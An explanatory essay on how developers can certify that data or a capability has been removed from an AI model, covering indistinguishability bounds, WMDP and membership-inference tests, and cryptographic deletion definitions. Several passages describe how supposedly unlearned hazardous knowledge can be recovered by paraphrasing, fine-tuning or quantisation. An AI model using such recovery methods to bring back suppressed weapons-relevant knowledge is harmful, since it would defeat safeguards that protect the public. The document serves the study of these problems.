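# Certifying that a capability is gone: indistinguishability definitions and elicitation tests

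## What it means to certify that knowledge or a capability is gone

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove something from a trained AI model, such as a person's records or knowledge that would help somebody build a weapon. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) traces the term to a 2015 paper by Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang. Early work mostly served privacy, especially the European Union's "right to be forgotten". Safety became a second motive with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In both cases, the developer eventually has to convince a regulator, court or customer that the removal worked. It signs an attestation, a statement of what it removed and how it established this, and the recipient has to decide whether to believe it. "Gone" can mean several things, and good evidence for one meaning can be poor evidence for another.

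### Weights, training and two cases

The AI models discussed here consist of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed recipe for doing arithmetic with them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. The developer starts with random values, then repeatedly feeds in examples, measures the error in each output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Fine-tuning continues this process on a finished model, using a smaller, more specialised set of examples. It usually costs a tiny fraction of the original training.

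Each training example changes many of a model's weights, and later examples change the same weights again, so no example is stored in a place of its own. This is why *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) warns against picturing a model as a database. A database administrator can find a record and erase it, but nobody can find the weights that hold only one training example. Developers can therefore cleanly edit only the training data, before training begins.

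Two hypothetical cases recur below. In the first, a patient wants her notes removed from a hospital's model, a small classifier that labels patients as having a high or low risk of readmission. The hospital knows which notes are hers, keeps the model on its own servers and could retrain it overnight.

The other case is a language model with about 8 billion parameters. Its developer plans to release the weights publicly, so anyone will be able to download, run and fine-tune the model, and the developer won't be able to take it back. The training text included a good deal of virology, some of it hazardous, spread over papers, textbooks and web pages that nobody has listed. The developer announces that the hazardous virology is gone from the model.

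### Data, facts and capabilities

The narrowest claim a developer can make is that the influence of specific, listed training data is gone. In *Position*, a paper on the overuse of the word "unlearning", Yoon, Jun and No (2026) want to reserve the word for this claim alone. In their definition, the forget set is the precisely listed data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. Training from scratch on the retain set alone gives the retrained reference, and unlearning has succeeded if the edited model is indistinguishable, or nearly so, from that reference. Because training begins with random weights and usually takes the examples in random order, two runs on identical data produce different models. The reference is therefore a distribution of possible models, and "indistinguishable" is a statement about probabilities, which researchers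 often make precise with two small numbers, ε and δ.

All this is practical for the hospital, because the forget set is just the patient's notes and the reference takes a night to build. It is impractical for the language model. Mercuri and colleagues estimated in 2022 that training a modern deep learning model could take several weeks and cost millions of dollars, and without a list of hazardous documents there is no forget set to leave out. Yoon and colleagues accept a stand-in for the reference, such as the last version of the model saved before the disputed data was added, provided the developer names it and states what it fails to approximate.

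Removing a fact is different from removing documents, because a model can still produce the fact after every listed document is gone. Bogen and colleagues imagine a model retrained without one person's records. When a user enters that person's address and demographic details, the model still produces the correct health status by generalising from similar people in the training data. Bogen and colleagues also give the real example of CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data included no unlicensed Disney images, but it can still draw something close to Mickey Mouse because it learned from people's holiday photographs.

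It is also hard to decide what forgetting a fact should include. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that is meant to lose the fact that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid stating that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital. The answer cannot be determined from training data, so somebody has to choose, and a certificate that the fact is gone can be no clearer than that choice.

A capability is something the model can do, such as troubleshoot a laboratory protocol, and it may rest on thousands of documents, none of which looks alarming alone. A derived capability is a general skill that the forget set helped to build and that extends beyond its individual examples. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains a model, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions from another company's model and later has to unlearn them. The model could refuse every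 problem in that collection and still be better at mathematics than it would otherwise have been, in which case it would fail a comparison with the retrained reference. But if the retain set is enough to produce a skill, the reference has it too, and correct unlearning leaves it in place, which would not reassure a regulator worried about virology.

### Removal and suppression

Removal takes information out of a model's weights, while suppression leaves it there and stops the model from showing it. In their survey *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) sort methods for language models by whether their inventors intended removal or suppression. The main technique intended for removal is gradient ascent, which reverses training by adjusting the weights to make the model less likely to output the text of the forget set. The suppression methods include training a model to reply "I don't know"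 and scrambling its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) when a forbidden topic comes up. Some suppression methods leave the weights unchanged and instead alter the prompt or block the output.

Ren and colleagues review findings that many methods meant to remove knowledge may in practice work by suppressing it. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes one way this can happen. Unlearning can create "spurious unlearning neurons", units inside the model that start suppressing the target knowledge without removing it. To a user typing questions, such a model looks the same as one that has lost the knowledge.

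*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), another survey, uses a series of levels instead of the two-way split. At the lowest level, the model no longer gives the forbidden answers to ordinary prompts, which protects against someone who can only type questions and asks them in the usual way. Above that, the knowledge is weakened inside the model but partly recoverable. True forgetting, the highest level, would hold even against an attacker who has the weights, and it remains an open problem for large language models.

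Two current Anthropic products show capabilities being suppressed but not removed. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as "the same underlying model". Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, the safeguards pass many flagged queries to less capable models, which in most applications are Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. The capabilities that Fable blocks are still in the weights, and vetted customers use them through Mythos. Anthropic lists a score of 85.1% for Mythos on a protein-design test.

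Anthropic presents this as a safeguard against misuse and does not claim to have unlearned anything. An evaluator with access only to Fable's public interface could mistake a weak biology answer for a sign of missing knowledge, because the answer may have come from a different model.

Whether suppression is good enough depends heavily on who holds the weights. Anthropic keeps its own, so a filter around the model stays in place. The developer in the virology case is about to release the weights, and as Bogen and colleagues point out, system-level guardrails cannot ship with an open-weight model; whoever downloads it would have to build them. Ren and colleagues suggest that data-protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal, whereas filtering harmful knowledge may need only suppression. That seems right for a model behind a company's own interface. For open weights it is nearly the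 reverse of what is needed, because the person the developer worries about decides whether the filter stays on.

### Measuring what is left

The usual test for hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). It has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. Because publishing truly dangerous questions would itself be dangerous, the experts who wrote the set asked about precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge, and withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive. The two models tested scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which is the best evidence in the paper that WMDP scores reflect hazardous knowledge. In the paper's unlearning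 experiment, the biology score of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The small drop in that average hid the loss of much of the model's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge an attacker needs, while one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. A low score is weaker evidence of missing knowledge when the developer has trained the model to score low than when nobody has altered it, because a model that suppresses the knowledge also scores near 25%. Li and colleagues looked for leftover knowledge in the model's activations with a simple statistical probe, which did only slightly better than guessing, but other attacks on unlearned models have since been more successful.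 Scoring 25% is also a different target from matching the retrained reference, because a model that never saw a hazardous paper might still use ordinary biology to rule out two wrong options and score well above chance. Yoon and colleagues class WMDP as a measure of how much a capability has been suppressed, since it involves no listed data and no retrained model to compare with.

The usual test for individual records is membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a given example was in the training data. Models tend to be more confident on examples they were trained on, so an attacker in the patient's case would feed in her notes and check whether the model is unusually confident. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argued against judging such attacks by average accuracy, which does not show whether an attack can identify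 anyone with confidence. They instead count how many true members an attack catches while wrongly flagging at most about one non-member in a thousand. After successful unlearning, the attack should do no better on the edited model than on the retrained reference. This test depends on knowing the false-positive rate. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that outsiders cannot estimate that rate for a large production model, because they do not know what the training data were or how the developer sampled them. An auditor inside the hospital has this information, but the patient does not. Data owners can get around the problem if they planted random identifiers in their material beforehand.

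### The parts of a certificate

Mercuri and colleagues define a certificate of unlearning as a set of verifiable claims that outsiders can recompute, together with enough material, such as source code, to recreate a past removal. They consider test results helpful but not enough alone. To be usable in both cases above, a certificate needs to state the claim, the procedure, the adversary it is meant to withstand, and the remaining risk.

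| Part | The patient's notes | Hazardous virology |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The influence of the listed notes is gone | The model cannot give serious help with dangerous viruses |
| Procedure | The hospital trained the classifier again without the notes | The developer fine-tuned the model against virology texts, then tested it |
| Adversary | Someone who can query the classifier and has a copy of the notes | Anyone with the weights, a rented graphics processor and some published papers |
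| Risk left over | The model may still predict her diagnosis from similar patients | An attacker may succeed with a method or budget the testers did not try |

A statement that leaves out the adversary is especially easy to misread. "The model no longer answers questions about dangerous viruses" can be true for someone using a chat window but false for someone with the model's files. The parts of the statement also have to match. A flawless record of retraining without the patient's notes supports the claim in its own column but would not support a claim about her diagnosis.

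There are three competing views on what evidence should support a certificate. Yoon and colleagues favor indistinguishability, which requires the developer to show that its model is statistically like one that never saw the forget set. Others favor elicitation tests, in which skilled attackers with stated access and a stated budget try to make the model show the capability it supposedly lacks. A third group would certify how the developer made the model, so an auditor would check what data the developer used and what steps it followed.

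## The case for indistinguishability from a model that never saw the data

UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and medical records from half a million people, lets its participants withdraw at any time. When some did, it emailed the researchers who held their data and told them to stop using it. One recipient co-wrote *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019). Researchers could easily delete the records from their files, but by then they had trained thousands of classifiers on the collection. The paper proposed that after a withdrawal each model should become what it would have been if the person had never taken part.

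This idea is attractive because nobody has to find a patient's influence in the weights. Her influence is whatever makes the model different from one trained without her data, so removing that difference removes her influence. By the same comparison, the model may keep whatever it would have learned from the other patients anyway.

### Exact unlearning

The strictest version, exact unlearning, requires the deletion procedure to produce each possible model with the same probability as retraining without the deleted data.

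Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, give an example in which the "model" is just an average. Suppose a hospital stores only the average stay of 1,000 patients, 6.2 days, and a patient who stayed 46 days withdraws. The hospital multiplies 6.2 by 1,000, subtracts 46 and divides by 999. The result, about 6.16 days, is what it would get by averaging the other 999 stays from scratch. Sekhari and colleagues also use the example to warn that a model can match one retrained without the withdrawn data and still become less accurate. If the people who withdraw are mostly those with long stays, the new average falls below the true average for patients in general, and exact unlearning reproduces that error.

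Retraining from scratch always counts as exact unlearning. Ginart and colleagues liken it to the one-time pad, a cipher that is perfectly secret but too cumbersome for most uses, though they point out that some simple models have deletion procedures that are both exact and fast. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) says that the only known way to unlearn exactly from neural networks is to retrain all or part of them. Most researchers therefore settle for approximating the retrained model.

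### The (ε, δ) definition

*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) shows why "close" should not be defined as having nearly the same weights. Suppose a model has one weight per input feature, and every patient has a feature that no other patient has. The weight on a patient's unique feature is above zero if she was in the training data and exactly zero otherwise. A procedure that shrinks this weight from 0.8 to 0.001 leaves the model very near the retrained reference, but anyone who sees the 0.001 knows that she was in the data.

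The remedy is to add random noise, enough to drown out whatever the procedure leaves behind, and then to compare probabilities and not individual weights. Let U be the unlearned model and R the retrained reference, both of them random. They are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every set S of possible models,

P(U ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(R ∈ S) + δ

and

P(R ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(U ∈ S) + δ.

P(U ∈ S) is the probability that unlearning produces a model in the set S. S can be any set of models, such as all those more than 90% confident that this patient will be readmitted. The two probabilities may differ by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 0 they must be equal. At ε = 0.1 the larger can be at most about 1.105 times the smaller, and at ε = 1 at most about 2.7 times.

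The slack δ allows for rare events in which the bound on the ratio fails. It has to be very small, because the inequalities permit a procedure that returns the original model unchanged with probability δ and works perfectly otherwise. With δ = 0.00001, that could happen in one deletion out of 100,000. Setting both numbers to zero gives exact unlearning again.

Both inequalities are necessary. An earlier relaxation by Ginart and colleagues had only the first kind, so retraining could produce some models that the deletion procedure never would. They noted that anyone with such a model would know that its developer had trained it from scratch.

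A certified unlearning algorithm comes with a proof that its output meets the definition, but published versions differ in what the proof has to cover. Guo and colleagues require the inequalities to hold for every dataset and every record in it. Triantafillou and colleagues fix one dataset and one forget set, and describe the result as a weaker notion. Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, require the guarantee only for most datasets that could have been drawn. The fixed version is enough for the hospital if the certificate covers only one patient's notes. To certify a procedure it will use for years, the hospital needs a proof that also covers future requests, including requests from people who have studied the model. Ginart and colleagues treat that last case separately, as robust deletion, because one of their algorithms is exact only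 if people choose what to delete without looking at its internal state.

### What ε means for someone trying to tell the models apart

The two inequalities are easier to judge as limits on a test in which someone receives a model and has to decide whether it is the unlearned model or a retrained one. The false positive rate, α, is the share of retrained models that the tester wrongly labels "unlearned", and the false negative rate, β, is the share of unlearned models that the tester wrongly labels "retrained".

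Let S be the set of models that the tester labels "unlearned". The first inequality, applied to S, becomes

1 − β ≤ e^ε × α + δ.

The second inequality, applied to all the models outside S, becomes

1 − α ≤ e^ε × β + δ.

Adding the two gives 2 − (α + β) ≤ e^ε × (α + β) + 2δ, and rearranging gives a floor under the total error:

α + β ≥ (2 − 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

Tu, Hu and Ma (2024) give a longer derivation of the same bound in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*. The derivation doesn't depend on how the tester picks S, so more computing power doesn't help.

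Balanced accuracy, the average of the tester's accuracy on the two kinds of model, equals 1 − (α + β)/2. Random guessing gives 50%. The table gives the highest scores that the inequalities allow when δ = 0.00001. It includes a false positive rate of one in a thousand because Carlini and colleagues evaluate membership inference attacks at roughly that rate.

| ε | Most true positives at 5% false positives | Most true positives at 0.1% false positives | Best balanced accuracy |
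|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 0.11% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 13.6% | 0.27% | 73.1% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 2.0% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.996% | 99.995% | 99.995% |

At ε = 1 the guarantee is useful but weaker than most people would expect from the word "indistinguishable". A tester who accepts a 5% false positive rate can catch at most 13.6% of unlearned models, and the best possible balanced accuracy is about 73%. Leaving δ aside, a regulator who starts out 10% sure that a model once contained the patient's notes can be at most 23% sure after examining it.

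At ε = 10 the bound rules out almost nothing, since the certificate would remain valid even if an attacker could pick out practically every unlearned model. Such an attacker may not exist. Tu and colleagues trained image classifiers with a nominal guarantee of ε = 50 and did no unlearning, and their attacks still did little better than guessing, possibly only because the attacks were weak. Anyone relying on the classifiers' safety would be relying on the results of those attacks, not on the proof.

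The same ε can also give different protection against different tasks. Tu and colleagues study a membership game in which the attacker gets the unlearned model and some records, and must decide whether the records come from the forget set or from data never used for training. They prove an upper bound on the attacker's advantage (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) that is twice the bound for telling an unlearned model from a retrained one. At ε = 1 the bounds are about 92 and 46 percentage points. Actual attacks may fall far short of these bounds, but a customer told that ε = 1 can't assume the 73% figure applies to membership inference.

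Pandey and colleagues think ε and δ are the wrong measure for models with many weights. They plot the lowest possible β for each α and require this curve to be at least as high as the one for telling apart two bell curves a fixed distance apart. This suits procedures that add bell-shaped noise, and in their analysis it permits an unlearning step that needs less computation for the same protection. They also call the distance ε, so a certificate that gives only a value for ε is ambiguous.

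### Attacks that nobody has invented yet

Unlike a test, a proof of indistinguishability covers anything an attacker computes from the released model, a property known as post-processing. The attacker might fine-tune the model, compress it, probe its activations or ask it ten thousand questions, but the outcome is still computed from the model. Each possible outcome corresponds to the set of models that would lead to it, and the inequalities hold for every set of models. The outcome for the unlearned model is therefore (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from the outcome for the retrained reference, with the same ε and δ. If the attacker's method involves chance, the argument holds for each possible set of random choices, and so for the average.

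A proof of indistinguishability doesn't depend on a list of attacks, so it also covers attacks that researchers devise years after the release. Pandey and colleagues require that the unlearned model leak nothing about the removed data, whatever anyone later does to it. Yoon and colleagues cite work on methods without such a proof, in which paraphrasing a question, a little further fine-tuning, or quantisation (storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory) brought back content that a model had supposedly forgotten. A guarantee that covers future attacks would be very useful to a developer about to release weights, because the release can't be undone.

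Indistinguishability is a relative guarantee, because an attack that succeeds against the reference model retrained without the data will succeed about as often against the unlearned model. If somebody could teach the reference dangerous virology with a rented GPU and some published papers, the same method would work on the unlearned model, even with a perfect certificate of unlearning.

The guarantee also covers only what the proof compares. It does not protect against an attacker who kept a copy of the old model, because no later procedure can change that copy. Whether it covers what the hospital stores internally depends on the definition. Ginart and colleagues count saved intermediate calculations as part of the model, so their definition covers those calculations. Sekhari and colleagues let the developer store summary statistics to speed up later deletions, but their inequalities apply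 only to the resulting model, so the guarantee would not hold against a thief who copied the statistics.

Developers can weaken the protection without changing ε. Yoon and colleagues accept several ways of measuring closeness, and developers may compare the models' behaviour, such as their answers to a range of prompts, instead of their weights. If they do, post-processing covers only what an attacker could compute from those answers. This may suit a hospital that keeps its classifier on its own servers, but it would be no use for an open-weight language model, because the attacker would have the weights.

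### Which model to compare with

Ginart, Guo and their colleagues compare the unlearned model with one produced by plain retraining, which is the natural choice. But if training involves no randomness, retraining always produces the same model, and an unlearning procedure that adds noise will almost never produce exactly that model. The developer then has to make the original training noisy as well, which Guo and colleagues do by adding a random term to the quantity that training minimises. This noise makes the model less accurate for everyone who uses it, even if no patient ever asks for a deletion.

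Sekhari and colleagues instead compare the unlearned model with one that was trained on the retain set alone and then put through the unlearning procedure with an empty forget set. The procedure adds the same kind of noise in both cases, so training can stay free of noise, and the developer adds it only when somebody asks for a deletion. Their definition includes the older one as a special case, because the developer can choose what the procedure does with an empty request.

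With this change, the model left after unlearning no longer has to resemble one produced by ordinary retraining. A procedure that sets all of a model's weights to zero, whatever the request, produces the same useless model with or without the patient's notes. It therefore meets the definition of Sekhari and colleagues with ε = 0 and δ = 0, but it would fail any comparison with plain retraining. More realistic procedures may do milder damage, and the definition permits that as long as the damage doesn't depend on the forget set.

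The choice of reference hardly matters to the patient, since the final model still depends almost entirely on other people's data. It matters more to a customer who expects the model to work as well as a retrained one. Sekhari and colleagues therefore pair their definition with a separate limit on how much the error on new examples may grow. The choice also matters to an auditor, who needs the developer's unlearning code as well as the training recipe to build this reference. A certificate that mentions indistinguishability is incomplete unless it names the reference.

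### Why not make training private from the start?

Guo and colleagues modelled their inequalities on differential privacy, a much older guarantee about training. Training is differentially private if it gives nearly the same distribution of models on any two datasets that differ in one record. A hospital that trained its classifier this way could leave the model unchanged after a deletion request because, as Guo and colleagues note, the model would already be close enough to one trained without the patient's record.

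The drawback is that training has to hide every record before anyone knows whose data will be removed. That takes a lot of noise, and according to Guo and colleagues most differentially private models lose significant accuracy even when ε is large. In one set of experiments by Tu and colleagues, ten-class image classifiers were right only 44% of the time at ε = 50 and 54% at ε = 600, even though values of ε that large provide almost no formal guarantee.

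Unlearning requires less than differential privacy because the developer knows which data must be removed. For example, a hospital's nearest-neighbour classifier stores all its training records and labels a new patient by looking up the most similar ones, so it is not private at all. But the hospital can instantly delete one record and completely remove that patient's influence, with ε = 0. Ginart and colleagues remark that even a system that published its whole dataset could support deletion in this sense. A certificate of unlearning therefore protects only the people in the forget set.

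The gap grows when many people withdraw. Under differential privacy, each additional record multiplies the permitted ratio by another e^ε. A guarantee of ε = 1 for one patient becomes ε = 10 for a group of ten, where the table above shows almost no protection, and δ also grows. To promise ε = 1 for any ten patients, the hospital would have to train with ε = 0.1 per patient, which takes far more noise. Ginart and colleagues add that standard methods require the hospital to choose the group size before training, when it can only guess how many people will leave.

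Sekhari and colleagues quantify the advantage by asking how many of n training examples a developer can delete while keeping the expected error on new data within a small fixed margin of the best possible. For a model with d weights, methods based on differential privacy can delete at most about n/√d examples, while their own algorithm can delete about n/d^(1/4). With a million examples and 10,000 weights, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, that is 10,000 deletions with differential privacy and 100,000 with their algorithm. The result applies to convex problems such as linear and logistic regression, where every local minimum of the training loss is also a global minimum, so it does not cover neural networks.

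Some of the reduction in noise is possible because the unlearned model and the reference share the same retain set. As *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) explains, the developer can inspect that data and add only as much noise as it requires. Differential privacy offers no such shared data, so if the amount of noise depended on the dataset, the amount alone could reveal which dataset the developer had used.

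### Who may use the word "unlearning"

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for claims that a model is indistinguishable from one that never saw the data. They argue that the label now covers several different guarantees, so test results for one get treated as evidence for another. Their example is TOFU, a language-model benchmark that originally compared each unlearned model with one retrained without the data. Several later papers used TOFU but dropped the retrained model, and judged success by how little of the correct answer the unlearned model reproduced. A model that refuses every question scores very well on that measure, while a retrained model would score worse because its guesses would sometimes be partly right. Researchers who optimize for this score will get better at producing refusals and call it progress in unlearning.

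Under their proposal, researchers would call the other techniques by names such as suppression, editing or refusal. The developer in the virology case would have to report that it had suppressed hazardous knowledge, and a regulator would know from this that nobody had compared the model with one that never saw the data.

Yoon and colleagues insist on indistinguishability from a model that never saw the data when somebody needs the training influence itself to be gone, or needs the result to survive later changes to the model, as with open weights. Many people who build safeguards will object that it only matters whether the model gives the dangerous answer. Yoon and colleagues agree that this is often enough when the risk lies in what users can extract through an interface. They answer the objection that nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model by saying that a developer who cannot justify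 a substitute for the retrained model should describe its claim differently. That is a fair answer about wording, but it leaves the developer without a certificate.

Another objection is that the retrained model may be the wrong target. It may give plausible but made-up answers where it lacks information, or reproduce the supposedly deleted fact because another document in the retain set contains it. Yoon and colleagues accept both outcomes, since their definition covers the influence of the listed data, not what the model will or won't answer.

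Finally, they discuss keeping "unlearning" as a general term and adding qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". They call this a reasonable compromise, provided each qualifier commits the speaker to a particular kind of evidence. For attestations, it would probably work as well as their own rule, and it requires less change from a field that already uses the word loosely. Under either convention, a developer who signs a claim of data unlearning has to attach a forget set, and nobody has drawn one up for the virology case.

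## Cryptographic definitions that compare a real and an ideal world

A hospital can replace its classifier with one retrained from scratch without a patient's data and still have her notes in a backup, her name in a server log and a copy of her file at a research partner. The (ε, δ) definition compares models, and most versions of it don't cover anything else the hospital holds. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, tried to define deletion for the whole organisation.

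Indistinguishability definitions come from cryptography. To define a secure system, a cryptographer describes an ideal world in which the harm cannot happen, then requires that nobody can tell the real system from the ideal one. In a simulation-based definition of deletion, the ideal world is one in which the deleted data never arrived.

### The hospital, the patient and everyone else

The definition has three parties. The data collector, X, is the hospital. The deletion-requester, Y, is the patient. The environment, Z, is everybody else: other patients, outside companies and any adversary. The environment may tell the patient what to send and when, so the guarantee has to hold even for the worst choice of data and timing.

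1. In the real execution, the environment deals with the hospital as it likes. Other patients send notes, look things up and make deletion requests of their own.
2. The patient sends her notes and at some point asks the hospital to delete them.
3. When the environment ends the run, the patient requests deletion of anything she sent and has not yet had deleted.
4. The ideal execution has the same hospital and the same environment, but the patient stays silent. She sends nothing, so she has nothing to delete.
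5. A distinguisher, D, receives two things from one of the executions: the hospital's state (the contents of its memory at the end) and the environment's view (every message it sent or received). D outputs 1 or 0 as its guess about which execution they came from.

The hospital complies if, for every environment, requester and distinguisher,

|P(D outputs 1 in the real execution) − P(D outputs 1 in the ideal execution)| ≤ ε(λ).

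This ε is a plain difference between two probabilities, so it corresponds to δ in the previous section, with the old ε set to zero. The number λ is a security parameter, such as the length of the hospital's random access codes, and ε(λ) must shrink faster than one over any power of λ. Such a strict measure would make differentially private output useless, because differential privacy has to hide every record all the time. Here, the hospital's memory may depend on the patient's notes in any way until she asks for deletion. Garg and colleagues also prove that if k patients leave independently of one another, the total error is at most k times the error for one.

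### What the comparison covers

The hospital's state includes its database, logs and backups as well as the model's weights. If the hospital forgets to delete a backup of the notes, it fails the test, because the ideal hospital never had them. It also fails if it stores files side by side and erases one, because the gap shows how big the missing file was and perhaps whose it was. Garg and colleagues recommend history-independent data structures, whose layout in memory depends only on what they now contain. A sorted list is a simple example, because the same records always produce the same list, regardless of which others were added and deleted.

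Even a log entry of a deletion request made on 3 May violates the definition, because the ideal hospital received no request. This is a problem for anyone who has to attest to the deletion, since the record of the request is part of the evidence that the hospital honoured it. Garg and colleagues accept that their definition may be stricter than some uses need. They sketch a variant in which the ideal patient sends the same kinds of messages with different contents, so the hospital may keep a record that it deleted something, but not of what it deleted.

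The environment's view includes what third parties see. If the hospital gives the notes to a research company, the company has seen them in the real execution but not in the ideal one, and the hospital cannot undo that later. UK Biobank, which shared its records with researchers, could not have complied with this definition. Under a weaker, conditional version for such cases, the collector is responsible only if the recipients handle deletions properly themselves. This version would suit a small storage firm that rents space from a larger one and forwards each deletion request.

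The definition also helps identify problems unrelated to storage. For example, an outsider might file a document under a patient's name. If the patient later deletes her account, the document disappears too, but in the ideal execution it would remain. The outsider can therefore tell from its disappearance that she requested deletion. The hospital can prevent this by issuing a fresh random code with each record, but a password that the outsider already knows would not help.

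All this assumes an honest hospital. A dishonest one can keep a secret copy, and Garg and colleagues point out that a collector generally cannot prove to a user that it has not. Their definition lets an honest organisation check its own design, but a customer who doubts the organisation's honesty needs other evidence. The formal model also let the collector reread its own random numbers without counting them as part of its memory. The collector could therefore encrypt everything with those numbers as the key, delete nothing and still satisfy the definition. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2023) closed this loophole by letting the collector read each random number only once and counting any number it keeps as memory.

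### One leaked bit

Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, object that the definition requires secrecy as well as deletion. They construct a service that deletes everything and still fails the definition. It gives each new user a random ticket and reports whether the number of tickets now in use is odd or even. In the real execution, the patient takes a ticket, an outsider takes the next one and receives "even", and then the patient deletes hers. In the ideal execution, the outsider is the only user and receives "odd". The service ends in the same state in both executions, with one ticket and a count of one. But the outsider's view differs by one bit, so a distinguisher can always tell the two executions apart.

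No message board or social network can comply, because its purpose is to show users each other's posts. Machine learning has a similar difficulty. Godin and Lamontagne note that the compliant learning system in the 2020 paper has no public interface for predictions, since these could leak the requester's data. Garg and colleagues had defended the secrecy requirement by arguing that a collector can no longer delete data once it has disclosed it. That is true of the copies other people hold, but we should still ask whether the collector deleted its own.

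The repair uses a simulator, an idea from zero-knowledge proofs, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To show that the second party learned nothing more, a cryptographer writes a program, the simulator, that produces the same conversation without knowing the secret. Godin and Lamontagne apply this to the collector's memory. Their simulator S receives only the environment's dealings with the collector, and has to produce a convincing copy of the collector's state after the deletion:

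(state of X, view of Z) ≈ (S(view of Z), view of Z).

If the simulator succeeds, the collector has kept nothing about the patient beyond what outsiders could have worked out from their own dealings with the collector. In the ticket example, the simulator goes through the outsiders' messages, adding a ticket for each one issued and removing a ticket for each deletion. Its list and count match the service's memory unless an outsider guesses the patient's random ticket. A message board built on history-independent lists passes in the same way. A developer could publish the simulator with the service's source code, so that an auditor could run both programs and compare the results.

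However, a collector can pass by revealing the data it stores. If it sends its entire memory to everyone who contacts it, the simulator can copy that memory from the environment's view. Godin and Lamontagne acknowledge this and reply that they are modelling honest collectors. Cohen, Smith and colleagues find the same problem in ordinary services. A message board that records who has read each post could keep a deleted post forever and still pass once anybody had read it, because the post would already be in outsiders' view.

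### Deletion-as-control

Cohen, Smith and colleagues instead let a service use Alice's data freely until she asks for deletion. After that, the service's memory may depend on her data only through the data's earlier influence on what other people sent to the service. They call this deletion-as-control, and they call the 2020 definition deletion-as-confidentiality.

The test checks whether the service's final state could plausibly have arisen without Alice. It first records the messages that everyone except Alice sent in a real execution, the random numbers the service used and its final state. A dummy then replays those messages word for word to a fresh copy of the service. A simulator may choose new random numbers for the replay, but they must be (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from ordinary random numbers, and the replay must end in exactly the same state as the real execution with probability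 at least 1 − δ.

In a decimal version of one of their examples, a service starts with a random digit, adds every digit it receives, keeps only the last digit of the total and ignores deletion requests. It starts at 5, Alice sends 7 and Bob sends 4, so it ends at 6. Without Alice, it would also end at 6 if it had started at 2, which was exactly as likely as 5. The service complies with ε = δ = 0 although it ignored her deletion request, because the random start had already hidden her digit.

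Suppose Bob copies Alice's post on a message board before she deletes it. The replay contains Bob's copy but not her original, so the board has to remove the original and may keep the copy. Under deletion-as-confidentiality, the board would have failed as soon as Bob read the post. The table gives the verdicts of Cohen, Smith and colleagues on four services, including their view of definitions that require matching a retrained model.

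| Service | Confidentiality (2020) | Simulator repair | Control | Matching a retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private file storage | Can comply | Can comply | Can comply | Does not apply |
| Public message board | Cannot comply | Can comply without deleting | Can comply | Does not apply |
| Model trained once and published | Can comply | Can comply without deleting | Can comply | Can comply |
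| Public directory with usage statistics | Cannot comply | Can comply without deleting | Can comply | Does not apply |

Under deletion-as-control, a developer may train the published model with differential privacy, then erase the dataset and ignore later deletion requests. As before, this protects individuals but not large groups. If everybody withdrew, the developer could keep a model that still works well, whereas a model retrained without their data would have learned from nobody. Cohen, Smith and colleagues think this fits privacy laws that give rights to individuals, but not cases where a developer should lose all benefit from data it had no right to use. They also admit that a violation of their definition does not necessarily make an attack possible. It only means that the service's state could not plausibly have arisen without Alice.

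### When retraining exposes the people who stay

Comparing a model before and after a deletion can expose the person whose data was deleted, as *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) shows for linear regression. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that perfect retraining, the ideal that most unlearning methods imitate, can also reveal the data of people who never requested deletion. Those people cannot be said to have accepted the risk by choosing to leave.

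The simplest case is a median. Adapting their numbers, suppose that ten patients stayed in hospital for one day, one stayed for w days, and twelve stayed for nine days, where w is either three or seven. The median of the 23 stays is the twelfth, which is nine days. If one of the nine-day patients withdraws, 22 stays remain, and the median, taken as the lower of the two middle values, is the eleventh, which is w. When the hospital publishes this recomputed median, it has unlearned the withdrawn patient's data exactly, with ε = δ = 0, but it has also revealed another patient's length of stay.

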